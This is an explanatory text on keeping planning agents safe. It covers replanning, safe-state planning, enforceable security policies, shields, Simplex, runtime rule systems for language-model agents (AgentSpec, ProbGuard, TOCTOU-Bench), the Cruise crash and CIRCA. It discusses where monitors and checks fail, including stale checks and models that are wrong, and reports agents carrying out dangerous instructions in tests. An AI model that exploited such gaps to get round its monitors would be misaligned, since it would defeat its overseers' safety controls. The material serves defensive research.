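Later systems kept the central idea that the agent should know why each action is in the plan. According to Fritz, the planner SIPE recorded how long the effects of each action had to last, and had eight rules for repairing a plan while keeping much of it. A 1998 framework by De Giacomo and colleagues simulated the rest of the agent's program from the new situation and replanned only if the simulation failed. XFRM sampled several possible futures after a surprise, so it could miss a problem that didn't appear in the sample. Fritz also complains that most of this work checks only whether the old plan still works, even though an event may have made a better one possible.

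A more serious gap for safety is that a kernel tests only whether the rest of the plan works if nothing else happens. For example, when the underwater vehicle is in l-1-2 with three actions left, regression gives the conditions that the vehicle is in l-1-2, the resource is in l-1-4, and both l-1-3 and l-1-4 are free. These conditions don't mention the ship waiting in l-2-3, because its position doesn't affect whether the plan works without further events. PLANEX would therefore send the vehicle into l-1-3, and the ship could then destroy it.

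### FF-Replan and the planning competitions

In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) described a planner so simple that they wrote of its "strawman nature". The planner won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, against planners that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

The uncertainty in the competition came from the agent's own actions, which could have more than one outcome. A gripper might drop a block, for instance. But a replanner treats an unlucky outcome and an outside event in the same way, since either one leaves it in a state that it didn't expect. FF-Replan works as follows:

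1. It removes the probabilities. The version that won in 2004 keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose the result it wanted.
2. It gives the simplified problem to FF, a fast classical planner.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and observes each new state.
4. If the state is one that the plan didn't predict, it plans again from there, using the same simplified model.

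In the 2004 competition, each planner had 30 attempts at each problem and 15 minutes for all of them. The winning version reached the goal in all 30 attempts on most of the block-stacking and delivery problems, where a planner can simply retry a failed action. Yoon and colleagues later ran the second version on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it hadn't officially entered. It had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine domains. Its successful attempts averaged under six seconds in every domain except block stacking.

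Yoon and colleagues thought most of the competition problems were too easy to show the effects of uncertainty, so they did not conclude that replanning had solved the problem. One harder problem from 2004 has two roads, one with spare tyres along it and one without, and a flat tyre with no spare is a dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner succeeded in all 30. In a block-stacking problem where blocks can explode and destroy the table, the two versions of FF-Replan succeeded 3 and 5 times out of 30. Every other planner scored zero, so reasoning about probabilities did not guarantee success at the time either.

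Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, replied by asking which problems a replanner handles badly. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarises their three criteria:

- There is more than one path to the goal.
- Where the paths divide, the agent's choice of action affects which one it follows, so the outcome isn't just luck.
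- There is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action, and the goal is possible after either choice.

Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, in which case someone will certainly put the ladder back, or climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

The obvious choice is to call for the ladder. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome treats climbing as safe, because the climb succeeds with a probability of 60%. It then chooses to climb because that takes fewer steps than waiting for the ladder. A planner that assumes it can choose the outcome also climbs, because it picks the outcome without the fall. In both cases the agent dies 40% of the time, and replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

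A third way of removing the probabilities gives each outcome of probability p a cost of −ln p. Climbing down safely then has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner makes the right choice. But minimizing the total cost of a path finds only the most likely path to the goal, which may not belong to the safest action. Suppose action A leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise, while action B has three equally likely outcomes, all of which lead to the goal. The best path through A has probability 1/2 and the best through B only 1/3, so the planner picks A, which fails half the time, over B, which never fails.

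Several later planners look a little further ahead. In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) divide the outcomes of each action into primary ones and exceptions. Their planner prepares for any number of primary outcomes but for at most k exceptions, and replans if more occur. The 2004 version of FF-Replan is the special case with one primary outcome per action and k = 0. With k = 1, the planner would account for the fall from the roof. Yoon and colleagues themselves tried simulating each available action several times before choosing one, and reported a significant improvement in the exploding-blocks domain. Both methods make dead ends less likely but don't rule them out.

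### How small risks add up

Dead ends matter more the longer an agent works. Suppose the vehicle has a 2% chance of destruction each time it crosses the shipping lane, independently of the other crossings. Its chance of surviving 50 crossings is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364

so the chance that it is lost at some point is about 64%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the risk per crossing would have to be about 0.1%, twenty times lower.

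If the 2% were the chance of a delay instead, the vehicle could expect about one delay in 50 crossings, and a replanner would deal with it easily. A high success rate on problems with recoverable failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. A 2% risk is also hard to notice in testing, because a vehicle that makes ten trial crossings has about an 82% chance of completing them all.

Replanning more often helped in one set of tests but usually hurt in another. In a game described in Chrpa's slides, a hero explores a dungeon among moving monsters. An agent that replanned after every event won at least 85% of the time, while one that replanned only when its next action became impossible won less than 75%. In the 2020 tests with underwater vehicles and shrinking platforms, the agent that replanned after every event usually did worse. On the three largest vehicle problems, its successful runs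 took around 100 actions, compared with 75 for the other agent, and the extra time at sea may have given ships more chances to hit the vehicles.

### Moving between safe states

In 2020, Chrpa and colleagues proposed to keep replanning but only in safe states, which no sequence of events can turn into dead ends. For example, a vehicle in a cell that ships can't enter is in a safe state and can wait there indefinitely. It leaves only when it has a short robust plan that will take it to another safe state whatever the ships do.

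Short robust plans are much easier to find than long ones, partly because this model limits what can happen between the agent's actions. After each action, only one set of events that don't interfere with each other can occur, so a ship moves at most one cell before the agent acts again. The robust plans of the previous section had to work despite any number of events between two actions, so even a distant ship could arrive before the agent's next action.

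The previous section ended with a ship that patrols the whole column between the vehicle and the resource. The vehicle is waiting in l-1-2 and needs two moves to reach l-1-4, across the ship's column. If the ship is in l-2-3, it can hit the vehicle as soon as the vehicle enters l-1-3, so the vehicle waits. If the ship is in l-3-3, it can get no closer than l-2-3 on its first turn, and by its second turn the vehicle has left the column. The vehicle can therefore cross safely whenever the ship is at least two cells from l-1-3.

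To check this in general, the algorithm uses a test much like the fast one in the previous section, but with one round of events after each action. Let p⁻ᵢ be the set of facts that events may have made false by step i. A sequence ⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩ is "safely applicable" if

pre(aᵢ) ∩ p⁻ᵢ₋₁ = ∅ for every i from 1 to k

and the final state is safe whichever of those events have happened. The complete procedure runs like this:

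1. Look for a robust plan for the whole task. If there is one, carry it out.
2. Otherwise, look for an ordinary plan with at most d unsafe actions in a row, starting with d = 1 and raising the limit until a plan appears. An action is unsafe if it can leave the agent in an unsafe state. If d passes a fixed threshold, give up.
3. From the current state, find the longest opening part of the plan that is safely applicable, and carry it out.
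4. If no part qualifies, look for a robust plan to the next safe state on the route. If there isn't one, wait for one turn.
5. Observe the new state and return to step 3, until the agent reaches the goal.

The planner enforces the limit in step 2 with credits. A safe action resets the agent's credits to d and an unsafe action uses one up, so an unmodified classical planner can handle the restriction.

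In one test problem, the vehicle's plan crosses a ship's route twice. At the first crossing, the vehicle goes ahead because it needs only five steps to get clear, while the ship needs eight to interfere. By the second, the ship has had time to come close, so the vehicle stops in a safe state, checks the ship's current position, and finds a detour that passes behind it, since this ship can only move forwards.

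An agent that starts in a safe state is in a safe state again after every pass through the loop, so within the model it never reaches a dead end. Chrpa and colleagues tested this in two domains, the underwater vehicle among ships and Perestroika, which comes from a computer game in which the player crosses a grid of platforms to collect objects. Some platforms are solid, while others shrink from large to medium to small and then disappear, killing anyone standing on them, and later reappear at full size.

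The baselines were the two simple replanners and an older danger-estimating method by the same team. This older method counts how many steps events would need to produce a dead end, and heads for the nearest safe state when the number gets too low. For half of the problems, the table gives the number of successful runs out of 100 and the average planning time per run.

| Problem | Replan when blocked | Replan after every event | Estimate danger | Move between safe states |
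|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 76 (0.2 s) | 88 (3.3 s) | 100 (1.4 s) | 100 (0.4 s) |
| Vehicle 3 | 50 (0.4 s) | 47 (5.1 s) | 80 (1.6 s) | 100 (2.2 s) |
| Vehicle 6 | 83 (0.8 s) | 61 (43.6 s) | 97 (2.7 s) | 100 (7.0 s) |
| Perestroika 1 | 24 (0.5 s) | 15 (2.7 s) | 100 (6.5 s) | 100 (0.6 s) |
| Perestroika 3 | 14 (0.5 s) | 13 (3.1 s) | 95 (7.3 s) | 100 (0.6 s) |
| Perestroika 5 | 3 (1.3 s) | 1 (6.3 s) | 83 (21.5 s) | 100 (2.2 s) |

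The safe-state method succeeded in all 1,200 runs across the twelve problems. The simple replanners did worst in Perestroika, where almost every route crosses platforms that can vanish.

The simulator produced exactly the events in the model, which makes a perfect score less surprising. Experts also had to tell the planner in advance which states were safe. The method needs the same knowledge of events as a robust plan, so it loses part of replanning's appeal. A fishing boat that isn't in the model can still run over a vehicle waiting in a "safe" cell.

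### Fairness, and the risk of waiting forever

The safe-state method guarantees that the agent won't be destroyed, but not that it will finish. To guarantee that as well, researchers usually add a fairness assumption that whenever a set of events is possible, it has some chance of happening. Under this assumption, if the ship can move away from the crossing, it eventually will.

Only progress depends on the fairness assumption. A vehicle in a safe state stays safe whatever the ship does, because the definition of a safe state covers every sequence of events. But if the ship anchors in l-1-3 and stays there, the assumption fails and the vehicle waits forever. The assumption also fails if an opponent sees what the vehicle is trying to do and blocks it on purpose.

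Fairness also doesn't limit how long the wait can be. Suppose that each turn has a 5% chance of a safe opening, independently of earlier turns. The average wait is 20 turns, and the chance of still waiting after 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A vehicle with a limited battery may run out of power before a safe opening occurs.

Even with fair events, the 2020 method can get stuck, because it limits the number of unsafe actions in a row without checking that the agent will ever be able to take them. *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena* (Chrpa, Pilát and Med, 2021) addresses this problem and gives the example of a vehicle that must cross a column of three cells while a ship moves up and down it. If the vehicle's plan crosses in the middle, the ship is always either in the way or one cell away, so the vehicle never has a safe time to cross. If the plan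 crosses at the bottom, the vehicle can go as soon as the ship reaches the top. The 2020 method does not favor the second plan, because both contain one unsafe action.

The 2021 method looks for plans whose dangerous stretches will eventually become passable. It relies on the difference between reversible and irreversible events. A ship's move is reversible because later moves can bring the ship back to where it was, while a collision is irreversible. If only reversible events can happen while the agent waits, waiting never rules out an arrangement of ships that was possible before. Under the fairness assumption, the arrangement the agent needs will eventually occur.

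In this method, an "unsafe bridge" is a dangerous stretch of the plan. If an action on the bridge helps make a fatal event possible, a later action must remove that possibility, as when the vehicle enters the ship's column and then leaves it. While building a bridge, the planner checks that events are too many turns away to block any action before the agent takes it, and that fatal events are too many turns away to happen before the agent is out of danger.

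This also means experts don't need to list the safe states, since the planner can work them out from the reversible events. Deciding whether an event is reversible is very hard in general (PSPACE-complete, like classical planning), so the planner uses a quick test that sometimes mislabels a reversible event as irreversible.

In the experiments, the new method reached the goal in all 16 problems. The 2020 method reached it in 5, got stuck in 8, and found no plan within ten minutes in the other 3. In Perestroika, the 2020 method's plans often went over platforms with only one size, which can disappear as soon as the agent steps on them.

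The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Chrpa and colleagues chose problems known to have a suitable plan, and an agent that couldn't proceed waited, so the 2020 method ran without its search for detours. Waiting slowed the new method too. In one problem, with three ships and bridges of five actions, a plan of 29 actions took 136 turns on average.

Both methods fail on some tasks that a careful agent could complete. One example is a row of three shrinking platforms, each with three sizes. No fixed sequence of moves is safe, because the third platform can disappear while the agent is standing on it, even if it is large at the start. An agent that commits to a fixed sequence before leaving the safe state therefore stays where it is. But the agent could step onto the first platform, look at the other two, and either go on or step back. This requires a policy that chooses moves based on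 what the agent sees during the crossing.

### A new plan needs a new proof

When an event makes the agent replan, the new plan has different actions and a different starting point, so the old safety proof no longer applies. The 2020 algorithm therefore repeats its safety check from the observed state on every pass through the loop, while a simple replanner checks only that the new plan reaches the goal.

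Suppose the softbot from the previous section has a proved plan to free disk space by locking a file, archiving it to tape, and then deleting it. After the first step, the tape drive breaks. If the replanner receives only the goal, the shortest new plan is to delete the file without archiving it, which is the harm the original plan avoided. The replanner must therefore receive the safety constraints along with the goal.

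Replanning can lose track of obligations the agent took on earlier. Suppose a softbot uncompresses a file under a restore constraint, which requires it to compress the file again later, and an event then interrupts its work. If the replanner uses the current state as its starting state, it treats the file as uncompressed from the beginning, so the new plan need not compress it again. The agent needs to remember the original starting state, or at least what it still has to restore.

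Replanning also takes time. In the papers by Chrpa and colleagues, a turn ends only when the agent acts or decides to wait, so the ships stay still while it thinks. Real ships keep moving, so if a check takes ten seconds, its result describes the world as it was ten seconds earlier. This delay doesn't endanger an agent in a safe state, at least from modelled events, but an agent that must replan in the middle of a shipping lane needs an answer quickly.

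Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, looked for ways to make the second proof faster. Her agents' plans are finite-state automata, which are networks of states with rules for moving between them, and the agents modify these plans by learning while they operate. She proved that certain kinds of modification always preserve certain kinds of safety property, so the agent doesn't need to recheck those properties. For other modifications, she developed incremental algorithms that reuse earlier work instead of verifying the whole plan again. These shortcuts apply when the plan changes but the model of the world doesn't. If an event has shown that the model is wrong, a fast proof based on that model will still give the wrong answer.

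## Checking each action just before it is taken

An agent that replans after every surprise needs a new safety proof each time, often with little time to produce it. A check on each action avoids this because it doesn't depend on the plan. The agent proposes an action, a monitor tests it against a specification, and the system carries out the action only if it passes.

The main advantage is that the check uses the current state of the world. A proof made on shore has to allow for every place a ship might be by the time the underwater vehicle reaches l-1-3, whereas a check made in l-1-2 can start from the ship's actual position. The check can also catch things that nobody modelled. If a fishing boat is in l-1-3, the sonar shows that the cell is occupied and the vehicle stays where it is.

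The check also doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a learning algorithm can be very complex while the safety rule it must obey is simple, so engineers may be able to enforce the rule without understanding the algorithm. The check doesn't need a complete plan either, which suits language-model agents because they often choose the next tool call only after reading the result of the last one.

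### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies*. He considered monitors that observe each step of a program and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done and is about to do, but not about what it might do later.

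Let σ be an execution, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of steps, let σ[..i] be its first i steps, and let P̂(σ) mean that the policy accepts σ. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each execution separately, without comparing it with others.
2. If ¬P̂(τ) for a finite execution τ, then ¬P̂(τσ) for every continuation σ. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
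3. If ¬P̂(σ), then ¬P̂(σ[..i]) for some i. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are "safety properties", which require that something bad never happens. In one of Schneider's examples, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this policy needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program first reads a file, and after that it halts the program on any attempt to send a message.

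A policy that every customer who pays must receive a service fails the third condition. However long the customer has waited, the service could still arrive, so a monitor can never detect a violation. A monitor can enforce a weaker policy that forbids the seller, once paid, from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can obey that policy by doing nothing. In the same way, a monitor can keep the underwater vehicle out of an occupied cell but can't make it bring back a sample, so a vehicle that never leaves port passes every check.

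A monitor can't enforce a deadline by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program halts. A rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource is still a safety property, since a violation can be detected as soon as the limit has passed. Halting would work if the limit were 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into a general theory. It divides actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example policy forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this because it can block logins, even though it can't prevent failures. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. No monitor can enforce this by halting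 the system, because the tick of the clock breaks the rule and the monitor can't prevent it.

Exogenous events are also actions that a monitor can at best observe. For example, suppose the vehicle and a ship must never be in the same cell. The monitor can block the vehicle from driving into the ship, but it can't stop the ship from running over the vehicle. To enforce the rule, it has to intervene earlier, by blocking any move by the vehicle that would let the ship run it over.

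*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI systems, gives a condition for this. A statement I about the world stays true throughout a run if

- I is true at the start,
- every step outside the system's control that could occur keeps I true, and
- every action that the safeguard lets through keeps I true.

Blocking actions meets the last requirement. To meet the one before it, engineers have to choose an I that outside events can't make false. "No ship is in the vehicle's cell" doesn't work, because a ship can enter the cell. "No ship can reach the vehicle's cell before the vehicle leaves it" might work, but the monitor needs a model of how ships move to test it.

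Some monitors have more power than the ones Schneider studied. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes work on monitors that can suppress single actions or insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could provide the service that the customer paid for if it had the means, but it still couldn't move the ship.

### Shields

A shield is a monitor that has such a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives a method for building one automatically from a specification and an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The underlying calculation treats the agent and its environment as players in a game:

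W₀ = the states that do not violate the specification

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ from which some action leads only to states in Wᵢ, whatever the environment does

The calculation stops when a round removes no more states. The remaining set, W, is the safe region. According to the model, the agent has at least one action in every state of W that is certain to keep it in W. While the agent runs, the shield checks whether every state that the proposed action could lead to is in W. If so, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes an action that stays in W.

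The repeated rounds matter because some states are hopeless without looking dangerous. In Perestroika, the game with shrinking platforms, suppose the agent's platform and all those next to it are small. Any of them could vanish on the next turn, so the first round removes this state. The second round removes the state in which the agent's platform is medium-sized and its neighbours are small, because waiting could lead to the state just removed and stepping onto a small platform could be fatal. The third round removes the state in which the agent's platform is large and its neighbours are small.

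Suppose a ship can move one cell after each of the underwater vehicle's actions. The shield then gives the same results as the safe-state method. It lets the vehicle enter l-1-3 when the ship is in l-3-3, but not when the ship is in l-2-3. Once the vehicle is in l-1-3 with the ship next to it, the shield no longer lets the vehicle wait.

In the paper's experiments, shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better.

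But the safe region depends on the accuracy of an abstraction that engineers have to write before the agent starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that they can't avoid this if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because otherwise nothing determines which actions to permit. Suppose a faster ship arrives that can cover two cells in a turn. It can move from l-3-3 to l-1-3 while the vehicle is in l-1-3 and sink it, even though the shield approved the vehicle's move. This can happen even when the shield has the ship's correct current position, because the abstraction has the wrong speed for the ship.

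### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture applies a similar idea to machines that move continuously. Computer scientist Lui Sha explained it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The machine has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, and a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can analyse fully. A decision module chooses between them.

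Before the machine runs, engineers work out its recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits. They often use a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where the vector x measures how far the machine is from its target state. The engineers choose the matrix P so that V decreases whenever the simple controller is in charge. The recovery region is then the set of states where V(x) ≤ c, with c small enough for the whole set to lie within the limits. The machine can't leave this region under the simple controller, because V would have to increase.

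In each control cycle, the decision module does the following:

1. It predicts the state at the end of the cycle if the complex controller stays in charge.
2. If that state is in the recovery region, it leaves the complex controller in charge.
3. If not, it hands over to the simple controller.
4. It returns control to the complex controller when the machine is well inside the region again.

In a constructed example, a warehouse robot is travelling at 4 m/s towards the edge of a loading dock. Its simple controller only brakes, at 2 m/s², so by the formula for braking distance the robot needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. The control cycle is 0.1 seconds, in which the robot covers 0.4 metres. At 4.6 metres from the edge, the decision module predicts that the robot will be 4.2 metres away after the next cycle and lets the complex controller continue. At 4.2 metres, it predicts 3.8 metres, which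 is less than the robot needs to stop, so it hands over to the simple controller. The robot brakes and stops 20 centimetres from the edge.

Suppose the dock is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², so it needs 8 metres to stop. The decision module still hands over control 4.2 metres from the edge, the simple controller still brakes as hard as it can, and the robot goes over the edge at about 2.8 m/s. Every component did what its designers intended, and the position readings were correct throughout. The error is in the recovery region, which the engineers calculated for a dry floor.

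### Rules for language-model agents

It's much harder to calculate a safe region for an agent that sends emails and writes code, so engineers usually write individual rules instead. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son, but the agent might know several people called Bob. A rule for this case has three main parts:

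- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to approve the transfer.

A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The system intercepts the agent before it acts, after it observes a result, and when it finishes.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agents produced programs for 422 of the instructions and refused or failed to produce one for the rest. The rules flagged 333 of the 422. In two categories, the programs did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers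 inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

The household tests used a simulated robot and instructions such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, but with AgentSpec it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight driving scenarios that had led a self-driving system to break traffic laws or get stuck, the rules prevented the problem every time. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

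These are good results, but the code and household tests provide little evidence about outside events. The danger in those tests came from the instruction, and the researchers knew the types of danger when they wrote the rules. The rule against spills, for example, allows the robot to pour water only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. This list is a small model of the world and has the same weakness as the larger ones. If someone has left a phone in the plant pot, the rule still allows the robot to water the plant.

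Rules written by a language model had more gaps. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write them. On new cases, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving problems. Some rules covered only the files named in the examples. Another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous.

### Where the 65.37% figure comes from

AgentSpec's rules react to the action the agent is about to take, which may be too late to prevent harm. A robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on has done nothing dangerous yet, and by the time a fire starts it may be too far away to help. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a monitor that estimates the risk of future harm.

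They start by recording the agent at work and reducing each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They then count how often one combination of facts follows another. In their stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the state where it was in the kitchen and the stove was off, so the estimated probability is 16.85%. To avoid treating rare transitions as impossible, they add one to each count:

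p(s → s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

Here n(s, s′) is the number of times that s′ followed s, n(s) is the number of transitions from s, and k(s) is the number of transitions from s that experts consider possible. Transitions that the experts have ruled out get a probability of zero. The monitor uses these numbers to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and it intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ.

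In the household tests, the agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

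The survey by Dantas and colleagues calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in language-model agents, and reports that it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one household study. That number comes from the last row of this table: (40.63 − 14.07)/40.63 = 65.37%. The survey's wording could mislead in two ways. First, the percentages seem to be shares of runs, not actions, because the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100% without a monitor. Second, the monitor in these runs only added a warning to the prompt, which the agent was free to ignore, and didn't block any actions. The result therefore depends on how well GPT-4o-mini responds to warnings, and a newer model might do better or worse.

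Even so, warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at θ = 0.5. Stopping it at θ = 0.9 cut unsafe runs by 93.6%, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten.

The driving tests show how hard it is to choose a threshold. The headline result, up to 38.66 seconds' warning of a collision, came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe drive. At θ = 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of them. Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, but the warning time then ranged from 15.84 seconds down to 0.01 seconds, and was less than a second in three of the seven scenarios. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for each calculation.

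Like a shield, ProbGuard relies on a model that its designers build in advance and don't update while the agent is working. They used 30 recorded runs for each task or scenario. By their calculation, estimating the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. Even with that many runs, the statistical guarantee would cover only the conditions in which the runs were recorded, so it would no longer apply if a new dog started knocking the stove's controls.

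Dantas and colleagues are cautious about the field as a whole. They note that the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short periods, and they give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty.

### How quickly a check goes out of date

A check just before an action is still a check before the action. If relevant changes arrive independently at an average rate r, the chance that at least one has occurred by time t after the check is

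1 − exp(−rt)

The table shows what this means if the world changes in a relevant way once every ten minutes on average.

| Time since the check | Chance that it is out of date | Where such a delay might arise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | 0.01% | Two tool calls joined into one |
| 1.7 seconds | 0.3% | Two separate tool calls |
| 30 seconds | 5% | A long calculation |
| 5 minutes | 39% | A slow physical action |
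| 20 minutes | 86% | A person who has to approve the action |

Human approval is a common safeguard, and AgentSpec uses it for the transfer to Bob. But if the user takes 20 minutes to answer, then at this rate the facts the agent showed them have probably changed, so the system should repeat its automatic checks after the user approves.

The five-minute row covers a delay that a faster monitor cannot remove. If the vehicle takes five minutes to pass through a cell, the result of a check at the start has to hold for all five minutes. This is another reason a check on physical movement needs a model of what could happen next.

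Small risks add up here too. With a gap of 1.7 seconds, a single check is almost certainly still valid, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 checks is out of date is about 94%. Shortening the gap to 0.07 seconds lowers that chance to 11%. Not every outdated check leads to harm. The formula also assumes that changes arrive at random, so it doesn't apply when someone times a change deliberately.

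The gaps of 1.7 and 0.07 seconds come from Lilienthal and Hong, who built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench, named after the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. They selected the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that involve at least two tool calls, and judged 56 of them vulnerable to changes of this kind.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with an agent that used GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. It had information about what each tool does but not about what the user wanted. The best defence was to fuse two calls into one operation, so that the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. This cut the gap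 from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems inconsistent with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, which is 83%. It probably counts only what the automatic monitor detected, since 14% of 83% is about 12%. If so, the true share is much higher than 8% even with the defences, though the shorter gap makes each case less risky.

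An agent can remove the gap altogether if it can lock what it is acting on. The softbot that locks a file before archiving and deleting it prevents edits in between, but an agent can't lock a ship this way.

### When the fallback action does the harm

All of these monitors need a response for when an action fails the check, and an unsafe response can do damage. One of the rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec makes a car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres, which may prevent one collision but cause another with the car behind. The hand-written rule adjusts the following and stopping distances instead. For the underwater vehicle, an emergency stop is harmless in l-1-2 but could be fatal in l-1-3.

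A crash in San Francisco shows how this can happen. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. According to the order in which the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, the car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

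Cruise told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in a November 2023 recall report that its software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car tried to get out of the traffic instead of staying where it was. The recall covered 950 cars, and Cruise changed the software to keep a car stationary in similar circumstances.

Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a minor collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane endangers others. But like any action, it has a precondition, which is that nobody is under the car or in its way. The outside event that made a fallback necessary also made that precondition false. Fallback actions in general have this problem, because they run when something has already gone wrong, which is when the agent's picture of the world is least reliable. Tests under ordinary conditions may never reveal it.

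Engineers also can't solve this by making every fallback a full stop. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing after a collision needs to move if it can do so without hurting anyone.

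## Combining a verified plan with checks during execution

As the Cruise crash showed, a monitor needs a fallback that is safe in the circumstances. A planner can help by proving in advance that a safe response exists at every point of the plan, so that the monitor always has one to use.

The proof covers steps that are still hours away, but it applies only while the world matches the model. Detecting a mismatch requires new readings, which a monitor takes continually. The monitor can confirm the match only up to its latest reading, so some risk remains.

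Four designs combine a verified plan with checks during execution in different ways. CIRCA controls machines that must react within deadlines, ModelPlex checks whether physical systems behave like the model used in their proof, fail-safe trajectories protect self-driving cars, and SOTERIA supervises language-model agents.

| Design | Proved in advance | Checked during execution | Response when a check fails |
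|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCA | Every modelled danger has a reaction that is fast enough | Which planned reaction fits the sensor readings | Make a new plan |
| ModelPlex | The controller is safe in the model | Whether the readings and the controller's choices fit the model | Switch to an action that is safe in the model |
| Fail-safe trajectories | The next stretch of driving can end in a safe stop | Whether a new stretch has such a proof | Follow the last stop that passed |
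| SOTERIA | Every path through the plan obeys the rules | Each tool call and its result | Block the call, or end the run if a tool breaks its contract |

### CIRCA: reactions with deadlines

Musliner, Durfee and Shin developed the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture (CIRCA) in the 1990s. Musliner and Krebsbach (1996), in *Planning for Murphy's Law*, summarise its principle as "Anything bad that can happen will happen, at the worst possible time." They argue that probabilities don't matter when a failure is completely unacceptable. If a gripper can drop an object, the plan must cover that outcome, however rare.

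CIRCA's model contains the agent's actions, outside events, and processes that take time, such as another aircraft's approach. The planner works like this:

1. It starts with a list of every state the system might begin in.
2. It takes a state from the list and adds all the states that events and processes could produce from it.
3. If one of those is a failure, it chooses an action that prevents the failure and gives the action a deadline. Otherwise it may choose an action that brings the system closer to its goal.
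4. It adds every state that the chosen action could produce, and continues until it has dealt with all the reachable states. If it can't avoid a failure, it goes back and tries different actions.

The deadlines depend on worst-case times. For the agent's own action, the worst case is the longest time before it takes effect. For an outside process, it is the shortest time before it can do damage. A reaction is fast enough if

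d_wait + d_act < d_fail

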